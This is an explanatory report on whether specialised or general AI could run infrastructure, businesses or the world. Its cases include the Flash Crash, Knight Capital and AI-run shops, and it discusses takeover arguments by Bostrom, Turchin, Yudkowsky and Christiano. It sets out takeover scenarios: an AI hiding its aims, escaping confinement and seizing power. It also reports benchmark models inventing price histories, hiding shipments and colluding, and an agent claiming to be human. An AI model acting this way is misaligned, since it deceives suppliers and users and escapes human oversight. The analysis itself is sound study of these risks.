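In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. Google put the average energy saving at about 30 per cent. A separate local system checked every instruction, and operators could return to the older automatic rules at any time. Those rules would keep the servers cool if Google switched off the learned system, but they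 would use more electricity.

### A five-second pause in the Flash Crash

Stock and futures markets run much faster than cooling plants. Some programs post offers to buy and sell, others split large orders into small ones and send them wherever they're likely to find a match, and the exchange's computers match buyers with sellers. People choose the strategies and limits and are supposed to intervene when something goes wrong, which is hard when a price can collapse in half a second.

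On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate US futures and securities markets, reported on it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The trouble started with a fund manager selling about $4 billion of E-mini contracts, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The manager's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

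That rule makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, first bought from the fund manager and then traded contracts back and forth among themselves. If 1,000 contracts change hands ten times in a minute, the volume is 10,000, so the program tries to sell 900 more in the next minute even though no new investor has bought anything. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell by about 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

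At 2:45:28, the price dropped another 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second. Software at CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, automatically responded to the drop by pausing trading for five seconds. Traders and their programs could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

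The exchange ended the fall with a five-second pause in trading, without anyone switching off the fund manager's program, which had helped cause the fall. That program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The pause was too short for most people to do anything useful, but it gave other programs plenty of time to post new offers.

The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, but doesn't prove it. The rule responds to sudden drops, and a drop caused by a brief absence of buyers might reverse without a pause. The pause also didn't protect many individual shares that lost their buyers, some of which traded for a cent before the exchanges cancelled those trades. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if serious news were driving prices down, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

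### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost control of an order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Two years later, the firm moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not check whether the function still worked. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a software setting that had once turned on Power Peg, so the eighth server would run the old function when the right kind of order arrived.

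Those orders came when the market opened on 1 August. The eighth server kept sending out trades for orders that it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or some 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million. (The SEC press release gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the findings use it for completed trades.)

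Knight had some warning. From about 8:01 that morning, its computers sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff could see the account filling up when the market opened, but it combined positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell which source these came from.

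The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop the router, even though it had no plans and couldn't resist them. The exchange had paused E-mini trading almost immediately because it had set the trigger in advance, and nobody had to understand the cause first. Knight's staff looked for the cause first. They could have limited the damage by cutting the router off from the market, but that would also have interrupted legitimate business, and in the first few minutes they didn't know how bad the problem was.

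Neither failure shows that these markets need general AI to run them. The programs traded quickly and competently on ordinary days but went wrong in situations their designers hadn't provided for. A more general system might have detected that 4 million trades was an absurd response to 212 orders. A simple program that compared the two numbers would also have detected this, and the SEC criticised Knight for not having one.

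### General agents in charge of a shop

Language models have much wider abilities than any of these controllers, and several experiments have put one in charge of a small business. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be human.

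For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including records of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and most of its loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic also forced Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which in effect made a general agent work more like a specialised one. Anthropic thought this was one of the most useful changes.

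Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic pointed out that both ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. This is a problem for any plan to have one AI supervise another, if both are likely to miss the same things.

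The agents still made mistakes, and people could trick them. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. An employee also persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that colleagues had voted on a name for its chief executive, and Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they tested a version in their newsroom. It started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism reports that it ended in financial ruin.

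Anthropic's staff delivered the products, stacked the shelves and resolved problems the agents ran into. They also controlled purchases, because Claudius could not pay and had to ask a person each time.

### Simulated years and real wages

Andon Labs also built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine without help. It starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, while paying daily fees and coping with failed deliveries.

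Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 early in 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5, which made $11,182. These are averages of only five or six runs, and individual runs vary a lot, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

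The models made some of the money dishonestly. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier contest between rival vending machines, models agreed on minimum prices by email and then broke the agreements, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The benchmark counts only the final bank balance, so its scores don't separate well-run businesses from ones that cheat successfully, a difference that would matter a great deal for a controller with real suppliers.

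Andon Labs has since tried this with real money and real employees. In spring 2026, it gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, hired decorators by phone and recruited two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but persuaded one of the two to come in at the last minute. People at Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and remained the legal employers, and the staff had guaranteed pay.

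The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg. Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the attendance policy that Luna had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A visitor in September found no customers and a business still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

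A second real business, a Stockholm café run by an AI agent called Mona, made a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks, which is too short a period to show whether the café did well because of Mona's management or because it was a novelty.

Luna could handle a wider range of tasks than specialised controllers can, including interviewing an applicant, arguing with a painter and choosing books for the shelves. It was less dependable at remembering its own rules and at filling in a rota, a task that ordinary scheduling software does well.

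### How long a task can be

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures their ability to complete longer pieces of work. It times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then records how often an AI agent succeeds at each one. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The fitted curve has the form

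$p(t) = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure shows that the model did very well on the test but not how much further its abilities go.

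A 50 per cent success rate would be far too low for a power grid. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 80 per cent reliability on tasks of 4 hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 10 minutes. The 10-minute figure only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the required reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately.

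The horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work unsupervised. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Routine grid control consists of many short, separate decisions, so a protective relay can do its part for decades without being able to complete any of METR's tasks. Running a business involves longer projects, but METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly between fields.

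None of these experiments comes close to testing control of a whole economy. The largest competition grid had 118 substations, and Luna had two employees. Nobody has a simulation of an economy realistic enough to certify a controller, and a country could only run a real test on the economy its people depend on. Andon Labs could tolerate having nobody scheduled for its shop's opening day, but a government couldn't accept a similar failure in its food supply. Evidence at that scale is therefore likely to come from handing over real ports or payment systems one at a time, after people have begun to rely on the automated control.

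## Whether specialised AI could take or hold global control

Owners can choose to hand over ports and payment systems to AI one at a time, but taking control of the whole world would mean overcoming governments and armies that refuse. Holding that control would mean stopping anyone who later tried to end it. Specialised programs could help a great deal with both. The dispute is about whether they could do everything required or would need a general intelligence to direct them, either an AI or a group of people.

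### Bostrom's six abilities

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers", abilities that would give an AI great power if it far exceeded people in them.

| Ability | What it covers | Possible use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and other ways to improve thinking | Making itself more capable |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opponents |
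| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Recruiting supporters, or getting its keepers to release it |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Taking computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Buying influence and equipment |

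An AI wouldn't need all six abilities at the start. In Bostrom's main scenario, it first becomes better at AI research than its programmers and uses this to acquire the other five. It then makes a long-term plan and hides its aims while weak. If its makers have confined it, it escapes by persuasion or hacking. It acts openly only when it is strong enough to defeat any resistance, perhaps with weapons of its own design. Hacking, persuasion, money and new technology can partly replace one another here, but strategising is harder to do without because opponents will react to whatever the AI does.

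Bostrom thinks skill at strategising could also lead to the other abilities. An AI that planned brilliantly but programmed badly could get human researchers to choose it as the system to improve. Money would be less reliable, because the people a rich AI hired for the abilities it lacked might resign or go to the police.

A takeover by specialised AI would be less plausible if each ability it needed required general intelligence. Bostrom suspects that each does, but he allows for exceptions. A specialised engineering AI might be able to design molecular machines and do nothing else. Its user would describe roughly what a machine should do, and the AI would work out the design and how to manufacture it. If that technology were powerful enough, the AI's owner could dominate everyone else.

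If a narrow AI designed an unbeatable weapon, people would still have to order its construction, choose whom to threaten with it, and decide what to do when the other side responded. The decisive strategic advantage would then belong to a person or a state rather than to the AI.

### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case for doing without a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His argument has roughly these steps:

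1. Intellectual work consists of tasks that people can bound, with a set purpose, a budget and a time limit.
2. An AI service can do a bounded task without having any goal beyond it.
3. Developing a new service is itself a task of this kind, so AI services can do that too.
4. A large enough collection of services can therefore do everything a general agent could, including unfamiliar work.

The third step matters most because it covers events that nobody listed in advance. If a million electric cars started charging at once, one service could trace the cause and another could write a new rule for the grid.

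The first step is weaker at the top of an organisation. A goal such as "keep the lights on" has no end date, and someone has to keep turning it into tasks. Drexler would leave that to people and have AI planners offer them competing plans. This works as long as people understand the plans well enough to choose sensibly and have time to do so.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people out of such arrangements. He was discussing tool AIs, which give answers and leave the actions to people. Human approval is slow and expensive, so a firm that drops it can outcompete one that keeps it. He also expected agents to be better at learning, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to study, which calculation to run next and which experiment would be most informative, while a passive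 tool is limited to what people give it.

Google's learned cooling system provides some evidence for the point about cost. It began in 2016 as a tool that recommended settings. After operators found it too much work to carry out the recommendations themselves, Google gave the system direct control, which made it more autonomous but not more general.

Drexler can accept this result, because his services may include agents with bounded tasks. To refute him, Gwern's argument would also need the premise that one broad agent does better or costs less than many narrow ones working together. Recent progress gives that premise some support. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that general systems are increasingly taking over specialised functions. They also find that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing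 together. A developer who wants one ability is therefore more likely to buy or build a system with many.

Drexler expects that if an AI went rogue, equally capable AI services would already exist, and people could use them to detect and contain it. That would make it harder for an AI acting alone to seize power. This assumes that the services don't collude. Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion by making the services different from one another and restricting what they communicate. RAND's *AI as Strategist* describes a less orderly situation, in which AI agents acting as strategists for national governments gather to exchange messages.

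His services would also be available to anyone entitled to use them. A planning service could schedule a blockade, and a surveillance service could look for dissidents. Restricting AI to bounded tasks limits what it does on its own initiative, but a government can order as many of those tasks as it likes.

### Two proposals for a global guardian

Some writers want AI to control the world temporarily so that nobody can build a more dangerous AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the best-known proposal in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). He proposed a general AI, somewhat more intelligent than people, that would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots.

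Goertzel would limit the AI through its goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, from quickly raising its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin (2018) keeps the idea of a guardian but objects to Goertzel's version because it would still be superintelligent, so people would face the control problem they had built it to avoid. Its inhibitions would only help if the engineers had specified them correctly and the AI interpreted them as intended. An AI with a strong inhibition against changing its goals might also refuse to let anyone correct a mistake in them. Goertzel wanted the guardian to listen to people who thought it had misunderstood its goals, but the guardian itself would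 decide whether they were right.

Turchin starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and that somebody will build one anyway unless a power with worldwide reach prevents it. In his plan, that power would be specialised AI controlled by a nuclear superpower, most likely by a secret agency in the United States or China. It would first gain a decisive strategic advantage, then use that advantage to set up a global "AI Police". He calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and says he isn't recommending it. He would prefer countries to form a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, though he thinks it too would need AI to look for forbidden research.

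Goertzel's guardian could respond to events nobody had foreseen, but people might be unable to correct it. Turchin's software would be easier to switch off, but the agency running it might not want to do so, and everyone else would then have to force the agency to act.

### Step one: gaining the advantage

Turchin suggests many sources of advantage, including better codebreaking, drone swarms, cheaper weapons and a program that plays nuclear strategy as if it were the board game Go. The strategy program is the most direct, but it needs an accurate model of the world. He thinks a perfect model is unlikely without general AI and would be difficult to make in any case, because the real world is chaotic. A Go program relies on rules that people have already written, but an enemy government can change its strategy in ways that no set of rules covers.

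He therefore expects that a decisive advantage would take several kinds of narrow AI, along with the money, experts and coordination to combine them into one workable system. The agency's staff would do the coordinating, which makes the plan more plausible but also means that the general intelligence comes from thousands of people.

Turchin also weakens his own claim by conceding that most of the methods in *Narrow AI Nanny* offer only a "major" strategic advantage, not a decisive one. In this distinction, which he borrows from the researcher Kaj Sotala, a major advantage is enough to cause a catastrophe but not to dominate everyone. Turchin adds that the smaller the advantage is, the more violent and uncertain the attempt to use it will be.

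Nuclear submarines show how large the gap can be. A country that wanted to disarm a rival would have to find all its missile submarines, because any one it missed could destroy dozens of cities. Suppose the rival has ten at sea and an AI has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the AI would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one.

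Faster science could change those odds. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration and stress that nobody can yet measure how much AI speeds up science.

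Even a country with a decisive advantage might not know that it had one. The Soviet Union created uncertainty about its real position by claiming in 1947 that the secret of the atomic bomb no longer existed, although it didn't test a bomb until 1949. Turchin proposes getting ahead in intelligence-gathering first. He cites the British machines that helped to break the German Enigma cipher. The Allies could then read German messages and see no sign that the Germans were reading theirs.

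That kind of advantage is hard to use as a threat. Once a government proves that it can read its rival's secrets, the rival will change its codes and move its weapons. Turchin accepts that forcing a country to submit might require a convincing demonstration, but the demonstration could reduce the advantage.

He also thinks any such advantage might last no more than a year. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. An army that takes three years to learn to use a new system gets nothing from a one-year lead. Rivals may also attack first. A country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI brings gradual gains, but attacking its rival's AI programme becomes much more tempting if it expects that rival to gain a sudden and decisive lead.

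Turchin's choice of a secret agency also looks less convincing than it did in 2018. He put the US National Security Agency's budget at about $10 billion a year and expected secret programmes to outperform civilian ones, as they had in codebreaking. US private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, according to figures that Pruet and colleagues cite, and the large cloud companies were spending several times that on AI computing in 2025. An agency could still take over a company's models or combine them with secret data and weapons, but it would then be using some of the most general systems available, which Turchin wanted to avoid.

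### Step two: policing the world

Specialised AI would help most with holding power. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and roughly 180,000 informers, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. Watching 8 billion people at the same rate would take more than 130 million people, each of whom might refuse orders or change sides. Software can recognise faces, transcribe calls and search records without these watchers. Turchin points to face recognition in China and to Palantir, a US company whose data-analysis software New Orleans used to identify possible future criminals.

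Finding a few secret AI researchers is harder than watching a crowd. Suppose that a million people have the skills to build a forbidden AI and ten of them are trying to. The police program correctly flags 99 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten or so guilty ones, and human investigators or a more general AI would have to sort them out. The program would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) of flagging all ten. If ten new people tried every year, its chance of flagging all 200 over twenty years would be about 13 per cent (0.99<sup>200</sup>).

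The odds are better than that if the police can check everyone repeatedly, or if a dangerous AI needs a huge data centre that satellites can see. They get worse as training becomes cheaper and the work fits into smaller buildings. The researchers would also learn what triggers an alarm and avoid it, so whoever ran the police would need people or a general AI to keep updating the program.

Some AI systems that could win global control wouldn't help with policing afterwards. A surveillance system could keep watching everyone after a takeover, but Turchin acknowledges that a system for winning nuclear wars can't find a laboratory in a basement. Whoever won that way would have to invent a police system quickly, while other countries were still resisting.

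He is also concerned that the police would watch everyone except perhaps the people who ran them, and those people could be corrupt or want a more powerful AI for themselves. A government that took control of the world for nationalist reasons might not care much about AI safety, but it might still suppress rival AI projects because its own victory would have shown what AI could do.

Turchin leaves open whether the government would ban more advanced AI or build it to help, and neither option is stable. A government that bans it may fail to foresee new dangers, while one that builds it faces the control problem the plan was supposed to avoid. A narrow AI guardian might delay superintelligence for years, which could be valuable if others used the time well, but Turchin's plan includes no way to make the delay permanent.

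### Yudkowsky's objection to weak acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thinks no guardian can be both safe and strong enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the first people to control a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example of a powerful enough act is destroying every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, though he doesn't present it as the best plan.

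Many people hope for a weaker act. Yudkowsky says this would require an AI that is too weak to be dangerous but can still stop everyone else, and the act would have to be something people can't already do without that AI. He claims that nobody has named such an act because none exists. In his view, changing the world that much takes a lot of power, and an AI with that much power would not be weak enough to be safe.

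This is a serious problem for Turchin, but a narrow AI isn't necessarily weak, as top chess programs show. Bostrom's molecular engineer could be narrow and still strong enough to change the world. It would be very dangerous in the wrong hands even if it couldn't plan a rebellion.

Yudkowsky replies that he expects the methods that most easily solve hard problems to solve many others too, including ones the builders would rather leave alone, much as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The evidence is mixed. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, transformed the prediction of protein structures without learning to do anything like hacking or persuasion. The leading language models fit his claim much better, as their abilities have tended to improve together. Whether a world-changing engineering system would be more like AlphaFold or a language model is an important open question.

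The condition that people can't already do it is easier to dispute. Governments could agree to cap computing power, as Aguirre proposes, but they may not trust one another to comply. A specialised system that analysed satellite images and electricity use might provide that trust. The AI would contribute little, since the governments already have the power to enforce a limit. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that reaching an agreement is the hard part. The obstacle would then be political, and a more powerful AI might not help much unless it imposed the agreement by force.

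### Is strategic skill the real threshold?

The failures in Turchin's plan come mostly from opponents who hide, bluff and adapt. This suggests that an AI's skill at strategy matters more than how many subjects it has mastered. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post by benwr on the forum LessWrong, makes this point clearly. It introduces the term "strategically superhuman" for AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world.

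The post argues that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" are poor markers of the point of no return for humanity. They were designed to leave open which abilities matter, so an AI could meet the definition without being able to take over, or take over without meeting it. On the ten-part test in *A Definition of AGI*, for example, a deaf AI would lose a tenth of the score but might be just as good at organising a coup.

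Strategic power also depends on an AI's situation. benwr explained in the discussion of the post that an agent on someone's laptop counts only if it also has the resources to compete with the most capable human groups. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power. This condition avoids calling a clever but helpless system dangerous, but it makes the threshold hard to test for. Although a laboratory can measure a system's planning ability in an exercise, it can't easily determine what allies and money the system would have after a year in the world.

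Pruet and colleagues explain why a small gain in planning ability could suddenly matter. They measure a planner's horizon by how many decisions ahead it can reliably work out the consequences. Some plans contain a trap, such as a supply route that looks attractive until the eighth decision and then leaves an army stranded. A planner whose horizon improves from three decisions to four will still fall into this trap, but one that improves from seven to eight will avoid it. A side that sees further than its opponent can set traps that the opponent cannot detect.

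Foresight is limited in chaotic systems because small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every month, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten months, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about a thousand. An AI that understood politics far better than any minister might still be unable to predict an election two years away. It could have other advantages, such as reading every report that reaches the government and replying to all of them the same day.

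*Maybe we could call this something like "Strategic Determinism"*, a comment on a related discussion, raises another doubt. It predicts that narrow training will deliver many of the gains that people attribute to great strategy. Building large software systems, for instance, mostly takes memory and sound design decisions. Much of warfare may be similar, in that the side with more drones and better maps can win with an ordinary plan. Superhuman strategy may therefore be sufficient for a takeover but unnecessary if the AI or its owner is far enough ahead in other ways.

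In OpenAI's paper, Pruet and colleagues say that specialised models are already changing warfare, but they think general models may have the greatest potential to transform international security. They argue that historically, general-purpose inventions have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation, let European navies reach places that had been safe from them. OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The historical examples are also about inventions that helped some countries gain power, which is different from an invention running a country itself.

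They do allow for "spiky" AI, whose abilities are uneven, like those of the "jagged" systems that Bengio and colleagues describe. Such a system could be very dangerous without counting as general AI. To predict a takeover, it seems better to ask what a particular system and its allies could do against particular opponents than whether the system is general.

### Christiano's list of advantages

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, tried to answer that question in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge on Earth as people are today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano and Wiblin's introduction to the lectures names four areas where Christiano sees AI systems having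 an advantage over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

He said that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that think much faster than people and outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). BetaKit also reports his view that existing systems can carry out complex cyber attacks on businesses and governments.

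Specialised systems could provide much of what is on this list. Narrow programs already run in huge numbers and act faster than people. They can fly drones and could design some kinds of weapon. Politics is much harder to break into narrow tasks. Christiano warned that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. It could also leave the public unsure whether a crisis came from an AI, a government or a technology company. To do that well, it would need to understand what generals, union leaders and voters each wanted, and adjust when any of them changed sides.

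Christiano is describing general AI, so his list doesn't show that narrow systems would fail. It also depends on AI gaining those broad abilities soon. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his argument that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. For that to happen, skills learned on tasks a computer can set and score would have to carry over to armies and politics. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, which is a reason for caution, but this finding reflects current agents and not the far more capable ones Christiano has in mind.

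He puts the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government at about one in three within a year, if nobody slows down. He also estimates that building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of a takeover about 50%. He presents such numbers as subjective opinion, since he has no model or set of past cases from which to calculate them.

Many people also doubt that an AI that took over its developer's computers would go on to take over anything else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a crux in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano thinks humanity might struggle to recover if a much more advanced model took over its developer's computers. Mowshowitz agrees that this could lead to a wider takeover, because the AI might seek more power to protect what it had already seized. But the AI might also get the high score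 it was after and no longer need control, or people might notice in time.

A human faction could avoid that uncertainty about the AI's motives, because the faction itself would want control. Its members could bargain and recruit, and use specialised systems to run surveillance, drones and weapons. They would still have to trust one another and have enough engineers, soldiers and officials to keep the systems working. The more of that work machines can do, the fewer people could stop the faction by refusing to help.

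## Whether people keep directing what they have handed over

Governments and companies also depend on workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers who could refuse to cooperate, which gives people some influence even where nobody votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this dependence without seizing anything. Owners would hand over one job at a time to cut costs and work faster, until people had little influence over the institutions they live under.

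### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much, but far from all, of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly to the institutions' need for human work and thought. A government that wants a productive economy has a reason to build schools, whatever its ministers think of the public. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

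The economy needs people's labour, and the wages they earn give them influence over what it produces. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms that want this money have to make things people will buy. If AI replaces most workers, people will earn less from work, and firms will have less reason to make what people want.

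People's influence over the economy could weaken without making anyone poorer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 per cent to 6. Total wages stay the same but buy a much smaller share of what the economy produces, so firms gain more by serving whoever controls the rest. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

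Employers have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. Copying an AI worker takes only computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, few of which have an equivalent for software. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. In a simplified model inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise in the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so a government that watched wages would get little warning.

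States need people for taxes, for security and for applying the law. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need for taxes, so they can pay off the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Profits from AI could have the same effect. Automated surveillance and weapons would also make rulers less dependent on guards, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI systems might become too complicated for people to use without an AI.

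Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear. AI can now write, recommend and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people did much of the spreading, so the case is weak evidence that a culture could continue without them.

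### How one loss leads to another

If wages collapsed, voters could ask the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would help with poverty but shift the problem elsewhere, because the government would get its money from a few AI companies and citizens would depend on the government's payments. If a later government cut those payments, citizens would have no taxes or labour to withhold. They could still vote, but AI-driven media might strongly influence how they voted.

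The companies could also spend their profits on keeping the rules favourable. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A bad market can corrupt a healthy state through the same links that the state uses to correct it. Each company, government and user has its own reasons to adopt AI, so none of this requires a plot.

This argument relies on incentives and historical parallels, and it includes no estimate of how likely the outcome is or how long it would take.

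### Dependence without a single AI in charge

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two mechanisms that would make such a handover hard to reverse. The first is self-reinforcing dependence. Once some firms use AI to run their operations, business speeds up and their rivals need AI to keep pace. As those rivals adopt it, business speeds up further. The systems start with emails and office work and end up managing supply chains too large for any person to follow.

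The other is irreversible entanglement. As markets and infrastructure come to rely on AI, people lose the skills to run them without it, so switching it off becomes increasingly disruptive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. Self-reinforcing dependence might ease if all the competitors agreed to slow down, but entanglement would remain because training a new generation of dispatchers or accountants takes years.

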